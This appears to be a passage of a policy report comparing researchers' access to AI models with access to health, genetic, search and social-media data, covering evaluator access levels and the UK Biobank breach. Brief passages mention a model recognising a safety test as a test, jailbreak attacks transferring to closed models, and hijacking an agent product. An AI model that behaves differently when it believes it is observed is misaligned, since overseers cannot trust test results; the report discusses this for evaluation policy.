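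*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposite case, for simple access. It treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for a useful audit and points out that auditors can use the same tests on any model, whatever its design. It also holds that the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice.

The last claim has become harder to defend. Opus 4 recognised Scale AI's first scenario as a test, and did so again after the team changed all the names. The team rewrote the emails until the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned a test, but the model may still have treated the scenario as one. The team couldn't see the other two models' reasoning, so it couldn't report whether they had noticed.

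White-box methods also have limits. Casper and colleagues accept that techniques for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. A researcher who finds that a model represents an idea still has to test whether that representation affects the model's behavior.

### Three access levels for evaluators

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities. The levels correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and each includes everything in the one before. The group also assessed the risk of leaks at each level.

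| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Lowest |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Settings, tools and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Higher: evaluators might work out the model's size and design |
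| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients, training towards a goal the evaluator sets, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Highest: evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly weights |

Charnock and colleagues think leading labs could offer AL2 now without significant security risk if they used ordinary safeguards such as confidentiality agreements. To reduce the risk of AL3, they suggest keeping the model on the lab's servers or having evaluators work at the lab's offices.

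These ratings are judgments, supported by examples of attacks but not by a measured leak rate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how different kinds of access affect the risk of model theft as an unanswered question. A simple ban on sharing weights would not settle that question. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but some calculations that combine weights with activations could let a recipient reconstruct the weights.

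Even AL1 calls for more time than many evaluators get. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Open models as stand-ins

The argument for using open models instead is that many methods developed on them also work on closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the internals of open models to find text that defeated their safeguards, then tried the same text on closed models. Casper and colleagues counted attacks of this kind among the most effective then known against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

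But the attacks worked roughly half the time on GPT-4 and only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. A researcher who had tested only the open models could not have predicted either figure. Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks worked better on OpenAI's models because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Betley and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuning. Training on flawed code also produced alarming answers in several open models, but mostly less often than in GPT-4o. Experiments on open models were enough to show that the effect was not limited to OpenAI's models, but they were a poor guide to its size.

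Model weights are least useful for studying a company's safeguards and products. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using. Part of the problem was in ordinary software around the model, so a researcher with the weights of GPT-4o, or of any other company's model, would not have found it.

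An open model from the same company is a closer substitute, but it has the same gap. OpenAI warns in its documentation for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, that developers may need to add safeguards to match the protections on its hosted models.

Academics can learn a great deal from an open model about whether language models can deceive people, or how these models store facts, but they have to test ChatGPT itself to find out whether it gives teenagers dangerous advice.

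### When a hosted model changes or disappears

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model that writes computer code. Researchers had used Codex in about a hundred papers, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers could then repeat the experiments for a while, but only because OpenAI chose to keep the model available to them.

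A model can also change while keeping its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. They could make the comparison because OpenAI offered dated versions. A researcher who simply requested "GPT-4" in both months might have attributed the difference to the experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

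Labs sometimes restrict features for security reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that outsiders could recover some of a commercial model's parameters through its public interface. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the affected companies to make sure they had defences. Another group had independently discovered the same weakness, so keeping quiet would not have protected the models for long. Such defences, like those against distillation, can also remove outputs that honest researchers need.

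Stable access to a model doesn't guarantee that outsiders can repeat a study. Scale AI and Anthropic both tested Opus 4 and got notably different results. Scale AI had run its tests before Anthropic published its method, and the set-ups differed. In Anthropic's test, the model operated a computer desktop and had instructions that ruled out other solutions, while in Scale AI's it worked only with text. Publishing the full instructions would have helped more than sharing the weights.

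### The deeper access outsiders had by late 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. Evaluators got considerably more access during the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had also used a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. That access came with a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

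In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture stayed off limits. Detailed work on a model's internals would be difficult without the architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from its reports but can't veto the reports, and METR can publicly dispute the cuts. SecureBio has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

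In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It promised them access to checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the project, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This is close to the white-box work that was missing in January, although Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

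OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics thought the agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

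Government institutes have had deep access to safeguards in particular. AISI has tested OpenAI's models with the filters against hacking switched off, as OpenAI confirmed in August. But AISI could not verify before GPT-5.5's release in April that the model's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

As announced, none of these arrangements involves sending weights to outsiders, and most of the deeper access went to specialist evaluators that the labs had chosen. In 2026, Anthropic let university groups at Stanford and Oxford use a hosted tool to study about 250,000 conversations with Claude without reading users' private details. Anthropic says it could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse its models. The groups chose their own questions, but these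 had to be about how people use Claude, not how it works inside.

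## Health and genetic data: vetted access, breach and tighter platforms

Medical researchers were sharing sensitive files under contract long before AI labs were, and with far more people. For 12 years, UK Biobank, the British health study, let approved scientists download its volunteers' data. When sellers offered some of the data on a Chinese website in April 2026, UK Biobank cut off access for all researchers worldwide, including thousands who had done nothing wrong. No AI lab is known to have reacted to a leak so drastically.

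### What the volunteers agreed to

About 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their lives, gave samples and let the charity follow their medical records. They agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, could use the data for health research in the public interest. By 2026 more than 18,000 scientific papers had cited UK Biobank, according to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale online in China* (2026).

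UK Biobank de-identifies the data before sharing it by removing names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers and giving each person a code. The remaining data can still describe someone in detail.

Researchers get access under a material transfer agreement, the kind of contract biologists use for cells and mice. UK Biobank (2026), the report of an inquiry by the charity's board, describes the process. An institution first has to show a record of health research, and staff check each researcher's background. The institution then signs a non-negotiable three-year contract, promising to keep the data secure, not to pass it on, and to delete it when the project ends. It also has to report every year, and UK Biobank compares the published papers with the approved project. These terms are much stricter than those of Meta's LLaMA licence.

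UK Biobank follows a British framework called the Five Safes, which covers the data, the projects, the people, the setting where they work and the outputs. Until 2026 the charity met the outputs requirement by reviewing researchers' publications, and nobody checked every file that researchers took away.

### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them copies of its data, much as an AI lab sends out model weights under gated release. It began building an online platform in 2020 because the genome sequences of 500,000 people would fill petabytes, too much for most researchers to download. Researchers could analyse the sequences only on the platform, but could still download most other data. In mid-2024, well before the 2026 listings, UK Biobank stopped nearly all downloads and told researchers to work on the platform.

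The change made some research harder. Scientists abroad who worked on body scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank let some of them keep downloading data. About 200 institutions had exemptions by June 2026.

Stopping downloads also left existing copies in circulation. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 had not confirmed that they deleted it after their contracts expired. Many may have forgotten to reply, but UK Biobank could not know which. In June 2026 it set out to recall the old copies, as Moran (2026) reported in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*.

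On its platform, UK Biobank marked its own files as impossible to download, but researchers could still download their results, and no system checked whether a "results" file was actually a table of volunteers' records. The campaign group medConfidential pointed this out before the listings appeared, writing in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the charity seemed to run its platform "without output checking" and that nobody independent had assessed it.

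UK Biobank knew about the gap and was already buying an automated system to check files. It estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. NHS England, which runs England's health service, had insisted on such checks before family doctors' records could go on the platform.

### Records posted along with code

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results. *The Guardian* reported in March 2026 that some UK Biobank users had posted code on GitHub with volunteers' data still attached. According to The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. One exposed file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

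A *Guardian* reporter also found one volunteer's hospital record using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank says that this volunteer had cooperated, and that it knows of nobody identified without their cooperation in 14 years. That record is somewhat reassuring, but an ex-partner or employer may know the same facts about someone and would not ask permission.

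Eighty notices in six months is 160 a year, or about 0.7 for every 100 of the roughly 22,000 researchers who had access. That is close to the 0.5% yearly leak rate assumed earlier for recipients of model weights. It is only a rough estimate of how often approved researchers expose data, because one researcher may have caused several notices and UK Biobank surely missed some exposures. Most of these cases were also accidents that would be unlikely with a large model, because GitHub would reject the file.

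The inquiry's remedy was to leave researchers with no local copies, so that there is no data for them to post by mistake.

### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was on sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned marketplace where people sell to one another. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records. Murray (2026), the technology minister, told Parliament in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of these three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The inquiry found only tables of health and similar data, although The Next Web reported that genomes were for sale. Researchers had never been able to download the genome sequences.

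UK Biobank could trace the records because the coded numbers differ between projects. They work much like the fingerprints a lab can put in copies of a model. A seller's screenshot was enough to identify a project.

| Listing | Where the codes led | How the data got out, according to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login |
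| Second | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Unexplained |
| Third | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not on the project used a researcher's account |

The second case shows that a trace can mislead. Chao-Yang's lead researcher obtained the seller's dataset and said it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and matched it to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the screenshot in the listing contained codes that UK Biobank had given only to Chao-Yang's project, and nobody has explained how they got into the screenshot.

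The government at first spoke of three institutions, but UK Biobank eventually banned all four hospitals in the table. It asked Second Xiangya's university, which has its own projects, for assurances rather than banning it immediately. A wider ban would have given universities a stronger reason to supervise their hospitals, but it would also have punished more people who were not involved.

UK Biobank's chief scientist, Naomi Allen, blamed "rogue researchers". Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, called the charity "supremely careless", according to Computing's *UK Biobank data listed for sale in China in apparent breach*. The inquiry's findings fit Ritchie's account better. In two of the three cases, UK Biobank had never vetted the person who took the data, and the platform let them export it as results. But the findings rely heavily on what the hospitals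 told UK Biobank, which had little way to verify it.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But the sellers may have kept copies or sold them elsewhere. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, so it might never have heard of them without the email.

### More than six months without access

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request. It cut off analyses that were still running and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told volunteers that the charity would limit the size of files leaving the platform and have an automated checking system around the end of the year.

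The May date soon proved unrealistic. UK Biobank then planned to reopen in stages from September, if outside experts judged the platform secure and the public bodies that supply health records agreed (UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*). On 22 October Collins wrote that a security firm had approved the platform. On 13 November the charity was still waiting for permission from the government and the health data bodies (Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). Access seemed to be returning by early December, when the University of Manchester invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

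The new terms for using UK Biobank's research platform are tighter. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that they could not download any results at first. Staff would later check files by hand, with limited capacity, until an automated system arrived in 2027. Researchers could return only if they had finished their training and annual reports and their institutions had deleted the data from completed projects. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* also reports two-factor logins and automatic logouts after 15 idle minutes. Some researchers remained barred because they had not removed volunteers' data from private code repositories.

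Researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. The charity stopped taking new applications and postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027, according to *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). It waived storage charges and extended every project by six months. The extension was shorter than the closure, which had lasted nearly seven months by mid-November, and it did not extend doctoral students' salaries.

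Most volunteers stayed. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those the charity could contact. Slightly more, 166, had left after an earlier news story about Chinese researchers using the data. The closure was therefore not a response to mass withdrawals, though people may be less willing to join similar studies in future.

### What the inquiries found

The board's inquiry, which reported on 1 June, concluded that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data and to tell its own board and volunteers about the listings. The full board heard about the listings a week after the first email. Many volunteers learned about them from the news, and the inquiry found that this upset them more than anything else.

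The charity accepted all nine recommendations. It will create a security team, commission an outside review of its systems, audit the deletion of old copies and check everything that leaves the platform. It will also pay for independent research on how easily someone could identify a volunteer, because the inquiry found little hard evidence on this.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was making enquiries about the breach, which UK Biobank had reported within 72 hours. It was also conducting a criminal investigation into whether somebody outside the charity had broken the law by taking the data. The June report gives no outcome for either.

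### Trust, enforcement and openness

Some scientists concluded that vetting can't protect data like this. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), published in *Nature*, argues for replacing trust in approved institutions with enforceable rules. It supports keeping data in one place for scientists to analyse remotely, but accepts that authorised users could still misuse it. It therefore calls for an international accord with real-time auditing of data use, legal accountability and proportionate penalties.

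Such an accord would fill a gap, because UK Biobank could ban a hospital in China but could do little to a temporary employee there. But the accord would take years to negotiate and would achieve little unless the countries where leaks happen joined. Checking files as they leave the platform needs nobody's agreement and would probably have stopped all three sellers.

The case for openness is that UK Biobank has helped researchers improve the detection and treatment of dementia, cancer and Parkinson's disease, which a closed database would not have done. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called it "one of only a few powerful datasets we have globally", but also welcomed the end of downloads.

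Official policy also still supports sharing. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, published a policy in October that still aims to make data accessible and reusable, with added guidance on data about people (Innovate UK's *UKRI publishes new research data policy*). The government's guidance on genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), allows approved users access under set conditions. The guidance is based on the Five Safes framework, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

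Neither side still defends downloads, but they have yet to settle who may use the platform, how closely to monitor users, and who pays. Elena Simperl, a professor at King's College London, told AP that people treat the cost of maintaining such projects as an "afterthought".

### Controlled access in the United States

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and health data from many separate studies. Anyone can read descriptions of the studies, but researchers need approval to see individual records. *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions* (Paltoo et al., 2014) reports that dbGaP had by then given 2,221 investigators access to 304 studies, and that these investigators had published 924 papers.

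A senior researcher applies by describing the project and naming everyone at the institution who will use the data. A signing official, who has the authority to bind the institution, must approve the application. Collaborators at other institutions apply separately. A committee of government staff then checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to, since some consented only to research on a particular disease.

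Approval lasts a year, and researchers report on their progress when they renew it. They promise to report a breach within 24 hours, to destroy the data when they finish and not to try to identify anyone. Since January 2025, institutions signing or renewing an agreement have also had to confirm that their computers meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. Meeting it is a heavy burden for a small college, but an AI lab could use the same standard to decide which universities may hold a copy of a model.

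The NIH can suspend or end a researcher's access. The violations it has recorded include using data for an unapproved purpose and giving access to colleagues not named in the application. Journals can also penalize violations. In 2009 *PNAS* retracted a genetics paper because it published results from dbGaP data before an agreed embargo ended.

The NIH has also cut access in response to a risk, without waiting for a leak. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was in a study, using only the study's published averages. The NIH quickly took such averages off the public web. It later decided that the benefits outweighed the risk and made most of them public again, but that took ten years, which is most of a scientist's early career.

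In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled data, regardless of their individual records. UK Biobank, by contrast, had promised to treat British and foreign researchers alike, and after the listings it banned specific hospitals.

### Models trained on people's DNA

A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a researcher who shares a model may also be sharing some of the records it was trained on. The UK Biobank inquiry saw "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce those records.

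Under rules issued in 2025, the NIH in effect treats the weights of a generative AI model trained on its controlled genetic data as a copy of that data. Researchers may not share the model or its weights with anyone outside the approved project, or keep the model after the project ends.

This puts some academics in the position of an AI lab, with a model that colleagues want to examine but that they can't send out. Other approved researchers can train their own version on the same data, but that takes money and may not produce quite the same model. The rule also makes no allowance for models that memorise far less than others. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. The NIH could reasonably allow researchers to share models trained that way if they could show that the protection worked.

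Trained models are also a problem for UK Biobank's new checks, because nobody can tell by looking at a file of weights whether the model has memorised a patient's record, whereas patient records in a table are easy to see. A checker would have to test the model or refuse to allow its export.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

| | UK Biobank | dbGaP | Gated release of model weights |
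|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a leak could harm | Volunteers and their relatives | Study participants and their relatives | The lab, and anyone whom people target with the model |
| Who consented to sharing | Each volunteer | Each participant, sometimes for limited purposes | Only the lab |
| Who signs | The institution | The researcher and the institution | Sometimes only the researcher |
| Who checks | UK Biobank, through annual reports and a right to audit | The NIH, through annual reports | Often nobody, once the researcher has the file |
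| Whether the owner can recall copies | It can demand deletion but struggles to confirm it | The same | The same, if the licence requires deletion at all |
| Who gains from sharing | Patients, researchers and the charity, whose purpose is research | Patients, researchers and the public funder | Researchers, the public and sometimes the lab, but also its rivals |

The last row matters most for what happens after a leak. UK Biobank exists to share data, so it had to find a way to reopen, and its funders and thousands of users were waiting for it. A company that ended a research programme after a leak would disappoint some academics but could keep selling its products. The UK Biobank case is therefore good evidence that one breach can cut off everyone at once, but much weaker evidence that a lab would restore access afterwards.

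The government's role in the closure may be a closer parallel for AI. Ministers asked UK Biobank to pause access three days after they heard about the listings, and the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, though no weights had leaked. If the weights of a leading model leaked from a university, the government might stop a lab from sharing with academics even if the lab wanted to continue.

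Because its volunteers gave consent, a biobank has duties that an AI lab doesn't have. UK Biobank wrote to every volunteer it could reach, and any of them could withdraw. No lab has a list of the people whom criminals might attack with a leaked model, and those people have nothing to withdraw from, although they never agreed to the risk either.

Health data also stays sensitive for much longer than a leaked model is useful to attackers. A psychiatric diagnosis from 2010 can still embarrass someone in 2040, so UK Biobank can't relax its rules for old records the way a lab can for older models.

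Limits on how much data can leave a system protect large models better than medical records. A table with 20 facts about each of 500,000 people, at five bytes per fact, takes up only 50 megabytes, so it can be mistaken for a file of research results. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are more than 100,000 times larger. Even part of the table is worth stealing, since 1,000 rows expose 1,000 people, whereas a thousandth of a model's weights is of little use.

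## Social media data, search logs, virus sequences and source code

AOL and Facebook, unlike UK Biobank, shared data with academics only as a sideline, and neither went back to sharing it as freely as before. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, cut off some of its heaviest users but kept serving everyone else. Most of the unauthorised copying of the Unix operating system apparently came after the restrictions.

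### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 AOL, an American internet company, posted its subscribers' searches from March to May on its research website as a gesture to academics. World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) reports 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, about 32 per account. AOL had replaced users' names with numbers, but each user kept the same number, so readers could see everything a person had looked up in those three months.

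AOL's search logs contained enough information to identify some people. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reports that *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old in Lilburn, Georgia. Other searches contained Social Security numbers and medical conditions.

AOL withdrew the file and apologised. Its chief technology officer left, and it fired the researcher who had released the data and that researcher's supervisor, according to CBS News' *AOL Ousts Technology Chief*. The chief executive blamed employees for not showing their plan to the privacy team (The New York Sun's *AOL Swiftly Fires Chief Technology Officer, Two Others*). AOL itself had made the file public, so no academic had broken a promise and vetting the recipients would not have helped. The dismissals gave staff at other search companies a personal reason not to propose similar releases.

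Some companies did share search data around that time or later, in forms that revealed less about each person. *ORCAS* (Craswell, Campos and colleagues, 2020) and *The Archive Query Log* (Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describe the main datasets.

| Release | Size | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's MSN log, 2006 and 2009 | About 15 million queries | A new user number every 30 minutes, and an agreement that has expired |
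| Sogou, a Chinese search engine, about 2009 | 18 million queries | About two queries per user |
| Yandex, a Russian search engine | 35 million search sessions | Numbers in place of words and web addresses |
| Microsoft's ORCAS, 2020 | 18.8 million pairs of a query and a clicked page | No link between searches by the same person, and no rare searches |
| Archive Query Log, 2023 | 356 million queries | No users or clicks |

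The detail about MSN's changing user numbers comes from *Automatic Taxonomy Extraction from Query Logs with no Additional Sources of Information* (2015). Reimer and colleagues didn't need a search company's permission for the last release in the table, because they extracted the queries from pages that the Internet Archive, a digital library, had saved over 25 years.

Craswell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, call the AOL breach "a major setback" for similar releases, and Milani Fard (2012), in *Privacy Preserving Web Query Log Publishing*, also found that it had made companies reluctant to publish search logs. Companies also had a commercial reason to withhold them, since a leading search engine's logs would help its smaller competitors. Microsoft designed ORCAS to address both concerns. To protect privacy, it kept only queries that many different people had typed. If the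 threshold were 100 people, "panda" would easily pass, but a neighbour's name followed by an illness would not. To protect its business, Microsoft left out how often people clicked each page.

ORCAS is useful for improving search rankings, but researchers can't use it to study how a person rephrases a search that fails. For that, many kept using copies of the 2006 log that AOL had withdrawn. Reimer and colleagues counted 14 papers that used it, more than for any other log in their review except MSN's. Withdrawing the log therefore did little to protect the people in it, and academics were left with outdated data. *Reproducing Personalised Session Search over the AOL Query Log* (2022) found that after 11 years, 28% of the web pages it checked had titles with no words in common with the originals.

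### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who had permission to collect data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook allowed apps at the time to collect data about users' friends, and it estimates that Kogan's app may have reached the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. There is little evidence that this changed many votes, but millions of people lost control of their data because a friend had installed the app.

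Facebook began stopping apps from collecting friends' data in 2014. It learned what Kogan had done from a newspaper report in December 2015, and accepted written assurances that the recipients had deleted the data. It restricted its interfaces much more severely in April 2018, weeks after *The New York Times* and *The Observer* drew wide attention to the story. Facebook had known about the breach for over two years by then, so it was probably reacting to the publicity. A lab could likewise tolerate a leak that got little attention, then cut off academics because of one that made the news.

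The new limits covered Facebook pages, groups and events, and disabled tools that many academics had been using to study them. As a partial replacement, Facebook agreed to supply data to Social Science One, a body that let academics, rather than Facebook, choose the projects. The main dataset, on the links people shared, arrived almost two years later, in February 2020, with random noise added to protect privacy. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out about half of its American users. Letting academics decide who got access had not helped researchers check whether the data was complete.

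The breach also gave Facebook a lasting argument against research it had not approved. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. It cited a privacy agreement it had reached with the US Federal Trade Commission after the breach. An official at the commission replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

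Other closures followed without any comparable breach. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. The effect on research is easier to measure for X than for Facebook. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Reuters reported in November 2023, researchers described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Researchers who had lost a project were probably more likely to respond, so the share of all research on X that was affected can't be estimated from this survey.

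Meta replaced CrowdTangle with its Content Library, which mostly gives approved researchers hosted access to posts.

### A legal right to platform data

The European Union went further and made access a legal requirement. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Access had previously depended on companies' voluntary schemes, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and be studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children.

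The law gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Since 2023, they have been able to ask a platform for data that its users can already see, in a form researchers can analyse in bulk. The platform decides whether they qualify. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data, such as the recommendations people received. If the regulator approves them as "vetted researchers", the platform has to provide access. The Irish regulator does most of this work, because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

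A company can resist the first route, as X did. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. The access it offered was equivalent to a service that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for this. It treated any wait of more than two months as an undue delay and held that platforms can't forbid researchers outright from collecting public posts automatically. X had also rejected people who could not prove that their data would serve only research on systemic risks. The Commission answered that researchers don't have to prove that the data could have no other use, the German site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenzugang ist kein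 Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht*.

Researchers can also sue for access. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access until the end of June so that it could study the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain that German courts expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two, which is hard for academics who are still emailing a platform.

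On 15 July the Commission accepted X's promise to give researchers free access to generous volumes of data and to process their applications faster. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) welcomes the promise but doubts that it will last, because X made it under threat of daily penalties and was still challenging the decision in court. Samuel cites a tracker of researchers' applications in which X had not directly granted anyone access.

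No researcher had obtained data through the second route by 20 May 2026, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). It had then been almost seven months since the route opened and eight years since Facebook closed its interfaces. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A doctoral student could not plan a thesis around such slow vetting, though the delay is understandable in a new system that handles private data.

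Article 40 may soon matter for AI as well. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, noted in September that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it now searches the web and the law has no category for AI services. Researchers could therefore ask for data on how Europeans use ChatGPT, though the law probably does not entitle them to a copy of the model. Still, companies must comply with Article 40, whereas adopting a safe harbour for AI testing is voluntary.

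### GISAID and the terms that persuaded countries to share

A virus's genetic sequence is the order of the chemical letters in its genes. Scientists compare sequences to see how an outbreak is spreading and to choose vaccines, but those who collect them have often been reluctant to share them. For *Data, disease and diplomacy*, Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett (2017) interviewed more than 20 people involved and found that scientists feared a better-equipped laboratory would publish first with their data, while governments worried about being blamed for an outbreak or about helping to develop vaccines that their own people could not afford. In December 2006 Indonesia, which then had the most human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sharing virus samples.

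An earlier solution was a password-protected section of a flu database at Los Alamos, open only to scientists working on these viruses. Others resented it as a private club. GISAID, a nonprofit initiative launched in 2008, admits anyone who proves their identity and accepts its terms. Users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make their best efforts to collaborate with them, and they may not share the data with anyone who hasn't registered. Contributors keep any rights they had in the data, which they might lose by posting it in a public archive that allows anonymous downloads.

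The ban on redistribution helped GISAID attract data that nobody would otherwise have shared. By January 2026 it held 17.6 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19. GISAID (2026) calculates that the average country shares 90% of its sequences only through GISAID, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Like a government that is cautious about sharing virus data, an AI lab may be willing to share a model only if recipients can't pass it on.

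The same terms let GISAID suspend access without notice and end the agreement for no reason with 30 days' notice (GISAID, 2011). A dozen scientists told *Science* in 2021 about unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. One of them, Hinrichs, had lost access to bulk files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, according to *Science*'s *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. In March 2023 GISAID suspended a group of prominent virologists, citing complaints that they had misused data. It soon reversed the decision, The Hindu reported. According to the South China Morning Post, *Science* later described scientists who had temporarily lost access after criticising GISAID, which denied retaliating.

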